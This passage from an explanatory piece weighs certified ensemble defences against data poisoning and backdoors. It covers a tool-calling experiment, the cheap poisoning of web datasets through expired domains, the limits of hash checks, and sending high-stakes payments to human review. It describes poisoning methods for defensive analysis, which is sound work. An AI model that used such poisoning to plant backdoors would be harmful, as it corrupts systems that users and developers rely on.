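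Fine-tuning on untrusted examples is also practical when the model chooses from a fixed list, as in the tool-calling experiment. The developer still has to trust the pre-trained model. The developer should also first compare the vote against a single model fine-tuned on all the examples.

The case against certificates is that attackers can often afford to poison more data than certificates cover, while cheaper measures stop some of the same attacks. Many web datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain can change the content at its addresses. *AI Data Security* estimates that an effective attack of this kind costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for one large image dataset. Comparing each download with a published hash detects such a change at almost no cost and without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't help if the data was already poisoned when the publisher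 computed the hash.

The loss of accuracy also affects every user, even when nobody attacks. Even if a backdoor made the single ImageNet model wrong on every image with the trigger, and the vote of three models resisted the attack completely, the vote would make more mistakes overall unless nearly a third of all images had the trigger. Below that rate, the vote is worth using only if a mistake that an attacker chooses does far more damage than an ordinary one.

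A developer can limit this drawback by consulting the ensemble only for high-stakes decisions. An ordinary model could handle routine requests, and a payment above some limit could go through only if the certified vote matches the ordinary model's answer. A person decides when the two disagree, so the ensemble's lower accuracy leads to extra reviews instead of wrong payments.
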